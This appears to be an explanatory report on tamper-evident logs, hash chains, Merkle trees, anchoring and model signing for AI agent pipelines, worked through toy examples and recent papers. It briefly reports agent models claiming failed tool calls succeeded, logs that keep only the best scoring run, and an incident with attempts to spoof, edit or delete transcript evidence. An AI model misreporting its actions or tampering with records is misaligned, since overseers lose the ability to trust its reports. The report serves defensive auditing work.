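# Tamper-evident records and signed verifiers for AI agent pipelines: what they catch and what they miss

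## What can be altered in an AI agent pipeline, and who could alter it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, run code, edit files or start a training job. A pipeline of these steps produces files and messages that people rely on without having seen them made. For example, a customer may read a published test score, or an engineer may load model weights that someone else's agent produced months earlier. Tamper-evident records are techniques, taken mostly from older work on secure logs and software distribution, that let these people notice when a file or log entry has changed since someone recorded it.

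Regulation has made this question more pressing. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for some uses and on 2 August 2028 for others. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 leaves open which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

In this report, an artifact is any file or message that a pipeline produces or uses. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts datasets, model weights, prompt templates and execution logs as artifacts. The controller, which many papers call the harness, is the program that calls the agent's model, runs its tools and usually writes the log. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the controller and usually holds its keys and storage.

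### A small pipeline

Suppose a firm wants a small model that answers questions about building regulations. Its agent downloads a dataset of worked questions from a public host and fine-tunes a base model on it, which means training the model further on those examples. The agent then uses a search tool on another company's server to find the best published score on a standard test of 200 questions. It runs the new model on the same test, and the model answers 143 correctly. The agent puts that score on the firm's website beside the best published one.

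| Artifact | Who writes it | Who stores it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Its publisher | Public host, then the operator | Fine-tuning program |
| Base model weights | Another supplier | Public host, then the operator | Fine-tuning program |
| Fine-tuned weights | Fine-tuning program, which the controller starts | Operator | Scoring program, later users |
| Search result | Tool server | Operator, in the log | The agent's model |
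| 200 questions and answer key | The test's authors | Public host, then the operator | Scoring program |
| 200 answers and the score | The new model and the scoring program, which the controller starts | Operator | The public (score only) |
| Log of the run | Controller | Operator | An auditor, if one ever comes |

The operator stores a copy of everything. The controller writes the log and starts the programs that write the new weights and the score. The search result comes from another company's server but reaches the log only through the controller. An outside reader sees the website and whatever else the operator shares.

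### Digest, keyed hash and signature

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. A toy version could add up the digits of a number. The score file holds the number 143, so its toy digest is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. Someone who has recorded the 8 elsewhere can detect a later change to 153, whose digits add up to 9, but not a change to 170, whose digits also add up to 8. SHA-256, a real hash function, turns any input, whether one word or 40 gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Even capitalizing one letter changes the digest, which begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

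Anyone can compute a file's digest without a secret or permission, so a person who can replace both the file and the digest stored beside it can make the two match. The digest therefore has to be stored somewhere else. A match shows only that the bytes are the same. As Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, it doesn't show who made the file, whether anyone authorised it, or whether its content is true. Cesarano and Monperrus stress a further gap for model weights, since nobody can work out what weights do by reading them and a matching digest doesn't show how they were trained.

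A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation. Suppose the scoring program and an auditor share the secret word "heron". The program computes a digest over "heron" and the score, 143, and stores the result, called a tag, next to the score. Someone who changes the score to 153 can't compute the new tag without the word, so the auditor's recomputed tag won't match the stored one. *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, the standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), restricts the key to the message's originator and its intended receivers. A matching tag therefore assures the auditor that the score came from a holder of the key and has not changed since.

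The auditor also knows the secret key, so if the firm and the auditor disagree about the score, a judge can't tell which of them made the tag. Keyed hashes suit cases where the same party makes and checks the tag. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes an agent design that works this way. The controller makes a receipt for every tool call, with digests of the input and output and a keyed hash over them, and the agent's model never sees the key. If the model's reply gives the number of emails found in a search as five but the receipt records three, the controller can flag the reply. Basu calls these receipts "signed", as many papers on agents do, but a keyed hash is not strictly a signature.

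A signature, in the strict sense, uses two keys. The signer keeps a private one, and everyone may have the public one. Take the toy digest 8 again, and let the private key be 7 and the public key the pair 3 and 33. To sign, raise the digest to the power 7 and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2.

The signature is 2. Anyone can check it by raising it to the public power, 3, and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 2³ = 8, which matches the digest. For an altered score of 153 the digest is 9, so the check fails. With numbers this small, a reader could work out the private key from the public one in a minute, but real keys of this type have hundreds of digits.

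An outsider can check a signature without being able to make one. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, signatures can be used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signer, and give the recipient evidence to put before a third party. In practice, the evidence points to whoever held the private key, who may not be the intended signer if the key has leaked.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so it is unclear which signature schemes, if any, are affected. They did say that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, two of which, FIPS 204 and 205, are signature schemes according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*. An operator who needs signatures to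 remain secure for years has good reason to move to those two.

These tools are tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can notice a change, rather than tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can make one. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest log keeper from destroying or altering records in its custody, so they aim for detection instead. They add that detection requires somebody to examine the log, however good its cryptography, a condition that vendors tend to leave out. Zhao examines six common operator claims, including "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof", and concludes that no evidence can establish the tamper-proof part. A clean check shows that no change was found, but it doesn't show that no change was possible.

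### The manipulations

The literature has no common vocabulary for what can go wrong with a record. These are the names used throughout.

| Name | What happens | In the small pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Someone changes a stored entry or file | 143 becomes 153 |
| Deletion | Someone removes an entry from a log | A failed training run disappears |
| Truncation | Someone cuts off the end of a log | Everything after the first scoring run disappears |
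| Reordering | Someone changes the order of entries | The search appears to follow the scoring |
| Insertion | Someone adds an entry to an existing log | An approval nobody gave appears a week later |
| Substitution | Someone swaps a whole artifact for another | Different weights sit under the old file name |
| Replay | Someone presents an old, genuine artifact as current | Last month's signed score accompanies this month's model |
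| Fork | Two readers get different, internally valid versions of one log | The customer's copy has one scoring run, the auditor's has three |
| Omission | The log's writer never records an event | The controller scores the model five times and logs the best run |
| Fabrication | The log's writer records an event that never happened | The log holds a search that the controller never sent |
| False at source | The content was wrong or harmful before anyone hashed or signed it | The dataset's publisher got a third of the answers wrong |

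Several of these differ in when they happen. Deletion and omission can leave identical logs, but a digest computed while a deleted entry existed still covers it, whereas an omitted entry never had a digest. Insertion and fabrication differ in the same way.

Some papers draw the line elsewhere. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, sort the faults of agent records into omission, rewrite and fabrication. They use those words both for alterations they made to finished copies and for cases where the controller wrote falsely as it ran. Some of their omissions are deletions in the table's terms. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, test for edit, delete, reorder and fork, and count truncation under delete.

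Signatures alone don't prevent the replay of old records, because last month's signature on last month's score is still valid. The usual remedy is to have the keyed hash or signature also cover a value that goes out of date. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules outside the model, describes a memory store in which each record carries its writer's identity and a running counter, both covered by the keyed hash. The store refuses any record whose counter is not the expected one.

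Records can also go missing without anyone tampering with them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements on its own system's ledger when several processes wrote at the same time. The ledger silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. An auditor who finds a gap therefore needs other evidence before calling it a deletion.

Two properties, integrity and completeness, distinguish most of the cases in the table. Integrity means that the records have not changed since they were written, and completeness means that everything that happened was recorded. Editing an entry breaks integrity, while omitting one breaks only completeness, because every entry in the log is still exactly as the controller wrote it. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. Zhao cites the auditing standard ISA 315, which separates completeness from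 occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events took place. A fabricated search fails on occurrence even if its record has not been altered. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

### The adversaries

What a person can do to the pipeline depends on what that person controls.

An outsider with access to storage can edit, delete, substitute or replay files but has no keys. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for securing software releases, describes a real case in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which Codecov's users downloaded directly. Digests and signatures are most useful against this kind of attacker, provided that readers get the reference digest or the public key from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

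A supplier provides the dataset, base model or code libraries that the pipeline uses. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers found roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public host for model weights, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. They also report that early in 2026 attackers got into the release process of LiteLLM, a widely used library, and published a version that stole credentials. A digest taken from the same place as the bad file would have matched it. According to SLSA, its framework does not directly address a producer who is malicious from the start.

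The tool server writes the search result, so it can return a false one. The controller will then make a valid receipt for it. Basu explicitly excludes this case from the design's protection.

The agent's model writes the replies and the requests for tool calls, and it can mislead without ill intent. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes live agents whose tool calls return errors, time out or never run, while the model's reply says they succeeded. In a sensible design the model holds no keys and can't write to the log, but a model with broad access to a machine may have more access than its operators planned. Brömme recounts that investigators of a 2026 incident at OpenAI documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

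The controller writes the record, so it can omit or invent an entry before any digest exists. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the controller was the only writer in all of them. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. The audit was done by a language model, which quoted the file and line for every verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the frameworks and gave the other partial credit.

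The operator can do everything the controller can, and can also rewrite the log afterwards and re-sign it, because the operator controls both the keys and the disk. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating failures in multi-agent systems, includes a weaker adversary in its threat model, the "colluding recorder", who controls only part of the logging infrastructure and can omit, reorder or fabricate entries. Brömme observes that even an append-only log requires trusting the operator if the log is kept inside the operator's own domain. The usual safeguard against later rewriting is anchoring, which means depositing the log's latest digest with an outside party.

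A claim that a log is "tamper-evident" therefore means little unless the adversary is specified. Basu's receipts guard against the model, but fail if someone steals the key. The classic secure log of Schneier and Kelsey protects only the entries made before an attacker captures the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same boundary for agents. Crosby and Wallach distrust the log's keeper from the first entry, so they need two other assumptions, that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that clients behave correctly while sending in events. Their clients and keeper are different parties, but in the small pipeline the controller is both, so if the controller is the suspect, the second assumption fails from the start of the run.

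## How does a hash-chained log reveal changes, and which does it miss?

A paper laboratory notebook has numbered pages sewn into its spine, so removing or inserting a page leaves a visible trace. Digital files have no such binding, and *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed an equivalent for use by a service that certifies when documents existed. Each new certificate would contain a digest derived from the one before it. People now call this structure a hash chain, and every agent log discussed below uses some version of it.

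To add entry number i, with content eᵢ, the log's writer computes and stores the digest

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two values end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as zero. Each digest depends on the one before it, so the last digest depends on every entry in the log and on their order.

Adding up digits won't do as a toy hash here, because it gives the same total in any order. Instead, write the previous digest in front of the new entry and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the agent in the small pipeline ran the 200-question test three times and the model got 143, 131 and 128 answers right. The log then grows like this:

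- Entry 1: 0143 leaves a remainder of 46.
- Entry 2: 46131 leaves a remainder of 56.
- Entry 3: 56128 leaves a remainder of 62.

Suppose an intruder with access to the storage changes the second score from 131 to 141. A verifier, a program that checks records against stated rules, recomputes every digest from the start. For entry 2 it gets 66, because 46141 leaves a remainder of 66, but the log holds 56, so the check fails there. If the intruder overwrites the 56 with 66, the check fails at entry 3 instead, where 66128 leaves a remainder of 71 and the log holds 62. If the intruder overwrites that digest too, the verifier finds no mismatch.

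| Entry | Honest log | One entry edited | Edited, with later digests recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143, digest 46 | 143, digest 46 | 143, digest 46 |
| 2 | 131, digest 56 | 141, digest 56 | 141, digest 66 |
| 3 | 128, digest 62 | 128, digest 62 | 128, digest 71 |
| Check | Passes | Fails at entry 2 | Passes |

The recomputation is easy even with real hash functions. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that keeps hash-chained records of AI-assisted work. Nakrani reports that checking a chain of 100,000 events, which means recomputing every digest, took 1.21 seconds on a single processor core.

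### Why the latest digest has to be kept elsewhere

The rewritten log in the right-hand column is as valid as the original. The only sign of the change is its last digest, which is 71 instead of 62. To notice this, a reader must have recorded the 62 before the change and kept it out of the intruder's reach. A reader who takes the last digest from the log itself can confirm only that the log is internally consistent, which is true of both versions.

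Truncation is even easier to miss, because it requires no recomputation. If someone removes the second and third entries, the remaining log has a score of 143 with the digest 46, and it passes the check. It is identical to the log the firm would have had if it had run the test once and stopped, so examining the log can't distinguish the two cases.

In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a system that screens genome-editing plans drawn up by AI agents and records its decisions in a hash-chained log. In the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the verifier, and could cut the log short or rewrite it from any point and recompute the rest of the chain. They conclude that the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without privileges, but not a privileged rewrite. Their verifier therefore accepts a latest digest and an entry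 count that someone has kept elsewhere. They provide a software hook for publishing the digest externally, but don't run an outside store.

The entry count matters because an intact log keeps growing. A reader who has written down "entry 3, digest 62" can later open a log of ten entries and check that the third digest is still 62. If the log has only one entry, the reader knows that entries are missing. Someone could still cut or rewrite entries 4 to 10 without contradicting the note, so the reader has to keep recording new entry counts and digests.

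### Chains with a secret key

Another way to stop a rewrite is to build the chain with a keyed hash, so that an intruder who can write to the disk but doesn't have the key can't recompute the hashes.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use a keyed chain to protect the memory of agents that run unattended through many rounds of work. Their system also makes periodic checkpoints, in which a keyed hash covers the chain's digest, its length and several running safety counters. A shortened log fails the check against its checkpoint if the verifier has the newest one, but an old checkpoint would match an old, shorter log. Wu, Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't forge values under the key.

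A keyed chain's usefulness depends on that second assumption. The operator usually holds the key, so the chain protects the operator against intruders but gives very little assurance to an outside reader who suspects the operator.

An intruder may also take over the whole machine, including the key. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) address this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted second machine share the first key. After writing each entry, the logging machine hashes the current key to get the next one and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out any earlier key. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all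 the others and check the whole log.

Such an intruder can still delete old entries but can't forge replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time the two machines are in contact. The log also ends with a special closing entry, so the intruder can't pass off an earlier point as the proper end of a finished log. The one small hole is that an entry is unprotected if the intruder breaks in after the machine has written it but before the machine has erased its key.

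Nothing protects the entries written after the takeover, because from then on the machine logs whatever the intruder wants. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as a limit on any security measure, not a defect of theirs. They also point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion, which takes a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. (They mention that Cliff Stoll, in his hunt for a network intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.)

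The scheme suits a machine that logs accurately until someone takes control of it. It doesn't help if a controller misreports from its first entry, because there are no accurate entries to protect. The trusted machine must also belong to someone other than the operator, because an operator who holds the first key can derive every later one.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Plain chains can also require large proofs. To show that one entry belongs to a log, the log's keeper may have to hand over every entry between that entry and a digest the reader already trusts. In their 2009 paper, Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, while their own prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

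The saving comes from a Merkle tree. The writer hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) brought these trees into time-stamping in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. They credit Ralph Merkle with using them earlier for a directory of public keys.

If we add a fourth scoring run, with 137 correct answers, to the toy log and keep the same toy hash, the four scores give the digests 46, 34, 31 and 40. Hashing the first pair, joined as 4634, gives 75. Hashing the second pair, 3140, gives 36. Hashing those two results together, as 7536, gives the root, 67.

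Suppose a customer already has the root, 67, and the firm wants to prove that the third run scored 128. The firm sends the score with an inclusion proof, which consists of two digests, 40 and 75. The customer hashes 128 to get 31, joins it to 40 to get 36, and joins 75 to that to get 67. The proof needs two digests for four entries, seven for a hundred, and 27 for 80 million, because each extra digest doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The customer learns nothing about the other three runs. This helps a firm keep its records confidential, but it is little use to a customer who wants to know how many runs there were.

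The same tree also gives a short proof that a log has only grown. When the log had two entries, its root was 75. To show that the four-entry log still begins with those two, the firm sends the digest 36, and the customer checks that 75 and 36 together give the current root, 67. If someone had altered either of the first two scores, the check would fail. In a plain hash chain, an auditor would need to see every entry added between the two points.

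Proofs should take little computation because changes to a log go undetected until somebody checks it. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each client that submits an event gets a signed root back and must pass it on to the auditors immediately, before the client can collude with the log's keeper. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware made the signatures. Both rates are far higher than the rate at which one agent produces events.

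### Forks and anchoring

Suppose the firm keeps two versions of its log. The customer's version shows the score being published right after the first scoring run, while the auditor's shows two more runs before publication. Both chains verify, and so would both Merkle trees. The customer and the auditor can discover the fork only by comparing their digests with each other or with a digest stored where they both check.

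The ways of anchoring a digest differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust. The simplest is to sign the latest digest and send it to the reader. This commits the key holder to one version of the log for that reader, but the key holder can still sign a different digest for someone else.

A timestamping authority receives a digest, adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The reader has to trust the authority not to sign a false date. To remove the need for that trust, Haber and Stornetta chained different customers' certificates together. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into certificates it had already issued to other customers. A suspicious challenger can contact the next customer in the chain, ask to see their certificate, and continue along the chain. The service could then cheat only by fabricating a chain longer than the challenger is willing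 to check.

Their other scheme has no central service. The document's digest determines which witnesses sign and date it. If one in ten potential witnesses is dishonest and ten must sign, a forger would have to try about ten billion documents to find one whose witnesses were all dishonest.

A timestamp shows that a log existed by a certain date, but not when someone wrote it. A firm could invent an entire log the evening before anchoring it and still get a valid anchor.

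Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the roots in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places would keep copies and nobody could alter them all. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). The article includes two photographs from 2018 of Haber with the latest digest, printed in *The New York Times*.

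The 1992 paper also explains how to keep old timestamps useful when a hash function or signature scheme is about to fail. Beforehand, the owner gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers both the document and its old certificate. This corrects the authors' earlier advice to renew only the certificate, which isn't enough because someone who can find two documents with the same old digest could swap one for the other.

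A transparency log is a public, append-only log built on a Merkle tree. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that in Trillian, software for running such logs, each new record becomes a leaf of the tree, and any change to a record changes the single digest at the top. An operator can add its own log's digest to a transparency log as a record. The reader then relies on the transparency log's operator, and on other people checking that everyone sees the same tree.

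The last option is a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers so that no single party can revise it. The reader has to trust that the network stays available and doesn't reverse old entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour it for disputes between organisations that never agreed on an intermediary. For a firm's internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. For two parties with an agreed auditor, they expect a transparency log or a timestamping authority to be simpler and possibly cheaper. They didn't test those alternatives, so they base their case for the blockchain on what each option requires the reader to trust, not on measurements.

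| Where the latest digest goes | Whom the reader trusts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the operator | The operator | The operator can rewrite, truncate or fork the log |
| To the reader, with a signature | The holder of the signing key | Another reader may get a different digest |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | It may issue a false date, unless others can check its certificates |
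| A transparency log | The log's operator and those who watch it | Readers may see different versions if nobody compares them |
| A public blockchain | The network as a whole | The operator may anchor late, or lose the entries themselves |

No kind of anchor protects against losing the log's entries. A 32-byte digest can show that a log has changed, but nobody can recover the log from it. Readers also have to know which anchors count. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each operator must separately announce which blockchain account it uses. If two anchors from that account claim the same position in the log, the earlier one stands and the later one is evidence of misconduct. If a customer and an auditor checked different accounts, the operator could still show them different logs without either noticing.

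### How these logs did in tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their Agent Flight Recorder by adding its layers one at a time. The recorder writes down each tool call, links the entries in a hash chain, and gathers every 100 events into a Merkle tree. It then anchors a digest that covers both the new tree's root and the previous batch's digest, so a missing batch would also show. The researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 agent events and made each kind of change at ten positions, eight of them spread through the log and two at the very end. They ran the test once, with a fixed random seed. These are the numbers of changes that the verifier detected:

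| Manipulation | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deletion | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain detected 90% of edits and deletions, with no false alarms. The verifier missed only changes to the log's final event, which has no successor whose digest could reveal them. The same chain would have scored 99.99% if the researchers had tested all 10,000 positions, so the 90% is not a general one-in-ten failure rate. But the final event in an agent's log is often the one people dispute, because a disastrous action tends to end the run.

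In the test log, the Merkle layer closes that gap because the events divide exactly into 100 batches of 100, so the recorder has already stored every event's digest, including the last one's, in a finished tree. In a log that is still running, the newest events have no tree yet, and the final event is as exposed as it would be without the Merkle layer. According to the paper, detecting a cut-off end after a takeover requires a copy of the log on another machine.

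The fork result shows most clearly what anchoring adds. The researchers recorded and anchored one version of the log, recorded a second with a separate recorder, and checked the second against the first one's anchors. None of the ten forks matched. Each version was internally consistent, and without the anchors the verifier had nothing to compare it with.

The full system adds little time or storage. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds the tree and signs the anchoring transaction at the end of each batch. When the researchers replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

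Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. These estimates come from measuring the network's processing charge over 100 transactions on a test blockchain and multiplying it by assumed prices.

At one event a second, a batch of 100 events takes 100 seconds to close, and until then no record outside the machine covers its entries. Someone who takes over the machine just before the batch closes can therefore rewrite almost 100 seconds of history without contradicting any anchor. Batches of 10 would cut the exposed interval to 10 seconds and raise the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on the cheaper network to $22.95. That is less than a dollar an hour, since 100,000 events take about 28 hours at this rate. Batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents and leave almost 17 minutes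 exposed. Real agents work in bursts, so the interval varies. An operator can also anchor late, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching for the anchors.

Nakrani measured AuditWeave at 22.42 microseconds per event, against 0.24 without the chain, or 93 times as long. This relative overhead is much higher than the one Bindschaedler and colleagues found, mostly because the baselines differ. Nakrani compared the library with adding an item to a list in memory, while Bindschaedler and colleagues compared theirs with writing a formatted log entry. Both systems take tens of microseconds per event, and a single model call takes thousands of times longer.

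AuditWeave's verifier flagged the change in all 2,000 trials, 500 each for edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) reports the same detection rate for a keyed chain that stores signed human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. That test used ten-entry logs and ran 100 trials for each of five kinds of change: an edited field, a deleted middle entry, two swapped entries, a forged keyed hash, and a forged keyed hash with the next entry adjusted to match it.

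These scores largely reflect how the chains work. An edited entry has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching the original's 256-bit digest, so 500 trials give no better evidence about the cryptography than five would. The result depends on what the researchers let the simulated attacker do. Fernandez's attacker doesn't have the key. Nakrani's attacker changes an entry and leaves the other digests alone, and Nakrani explicitly excludes an attacker who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain. Nakrani acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the construction and that the trials only check the code. That check is still useful because a programmer can easily leave a field out of the digest by mistake.

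A hash chain alone does not reveal truncation, the removal of entries from the end of a log. If someone removes the last of the ten entries in the test, the remaining nine still form a valid chain, and a verifier would need the entry count from another source to detect the change. Fernandez writes that any deletion breaks the chain, which is true of the middle entry removed in the test but not of entries removed from the end. Neither paper reports a separate test of truncation.

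Fernandez also had 16 threads, which are parts of one program that run in parallel, submit 50 records each to the same log at the same time. All 800 arrived intact. This result is informative because records can easily go missing when many writers use a log at once, as they did from the ledger in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. However, that ledger's writers were separate processes, a case Fernandez didn't test.

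Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, sets a stricter standard for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. To count as tamper-evident, a log must reveal truncation and a complete rebuild of the chain, as well as the usual edits, removals and reorderings. Dos Santos's own program passed its tests for the last three, but its external anchoring was designed but not built, so the paper gives the program a partial mark.

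## What does signing a model or dataset prove?

An operator's log usually stays with the operator, so people who download the finished model can't check the log. Publishers therefore sign the model itself. A valid signature shows that somebody who held a particular key, or could log in under a particular identity, approved exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whether the bytes deserved approval, which depends on what happened before the signing, or how the model will behave, which also depends on the software around it.

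### From files to a signed manifest

A released model consists of several files: the weights, often split into pieces called shards, a vocabulary that turns text into numbers, and settings. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signature over a manifest, a list of the files and their digests. If the publisher signed each file separately, new weights combined with an old vocabulary would pass every check, even if nobody had ever released them together.

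Suppose the small pipeline's new model has three files. Their toy digests, made by adding up digits as before, are 23 for the weights, 16 for the vocabulary and 5 for the settings. The firm lists these in a manifest and hashes it the same way, which gives 2 + 3 + 1 + 6 + 5 = 17. The toy private key is 7, so the signature is the remainder when 17⁷ is divided by 33, which is 8.

A customer's verifier starts with the manifest. It computes 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17, so the signature is valid and the three listed digests are the firm's. The verifier then hashes every file on the disk. After some tampering, the comparison might look like this:

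| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest on the disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 | 27 | Changed |
| Vocabulary | 16 | 16 | Matches |
| Settings | 5 | No file | Missing |
| Start-up script | Not listed | 12 | Extra |

Any of the three faults is reason enough not to load the model. The extra file is the easiest to overlook, because a verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest won't detect it.

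Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights takes time, so the Coalition suggests hashing files in parallel and very large files in portions. Separate digests for each file also let users check only the files they mean to load, which helps when a host offers the same weights in several formats. Users then have to be sure their software loads nothing else.

An insider could alter a model between training and publication, so the Coalition recommends signing as early as possible and again at release. It also recommends checking the model just before loading it, not only after the download, since a file can change on the user's disk.

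The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry body, has standardized this procedure. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that is kept alongside the model, so publishers can sign the model without repackaging it. They can sign with a plain key pair, a company's own certificates, or Sigstore.

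### Short-lived keys and a public log

A private key that sits on a server for years attracts thieves, and replacing a stolen one is tedious. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) sets out the steps for an automated build:

1. The build service presents an identity token that names the project and the build script.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that ties a new public key to that identity.
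3. The build signs the artifact with the matching private key.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log.
5. The build service discards the private key.

The certificate will have expired by the time most users check it, so they rely on the log entry to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Google (2025) adds that anyone can audit the log for signatures on malicious files. Publishers can also check it for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

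The user has to know which signer to expect. A stranger can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own identity, so a verifier that accepts any valid signature gives little protection. OpenSSF's program therefore takes the expected identity as an input when it checks a Sigstore signature.

A verifier also needs a rule for files with no signature. Red Hat applied Sigstore to agent cards, the documents that describe an AI agent to other agents. In strict mode, its software blocks cards whose signatures fail the check but accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. Until Red Hat removes this exception, the Sigstore check can't detect when someone replaces a signed card with an unsigned one.

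A signature is the same wherever the file is stored. McCann (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. McCann wants distributors to add their own signatures so that software doesn't fetch a package with the right name from the wrong site. The distributor matters less to someone who already knows which publisher to expect, because a dishonest host can't alter a signed model without invalidating the signature.

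Adoption is uneven. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's program in April 2025, but the listing for the October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labels it alpha, meaning early test software. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically during upload. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face supported signing individual changes to a repository but had no stated policy on signing, though that finding is almost three years old.

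### Statements about how a model was made

A manifest identifies the files but doesn't describe their origin. Publishers can add that in a signed statement, usually in the in-toto format. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists the parts of an in-toto statement: the artifacts it is about, the type of claim, and the claim itself. SLSA, the framework for securing software releases, uses this format for build provenance. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) says that SLSA provenance records who ran the build, the instructions and settings used, and the digests of the components that went in.

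The firm in the small pipeline could sign a statement giving the model's digest, the base model and dataset used to fine-tune it, and its score of 143 correct answers out of 200. A customer can check the digest against the file. For the other two claims, the signature shows only that the firm made them. As Kainan and Hershman say, a valid signature doesn't show that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact.

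The Coalition relies on reputation to deter false claims, since users can stop trusting a publisher that signs one. This works only when someone is likely to discover the lie. The Coalition also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This is hard to believe, because a valid signature on a faulty model is good evidence of who released it.

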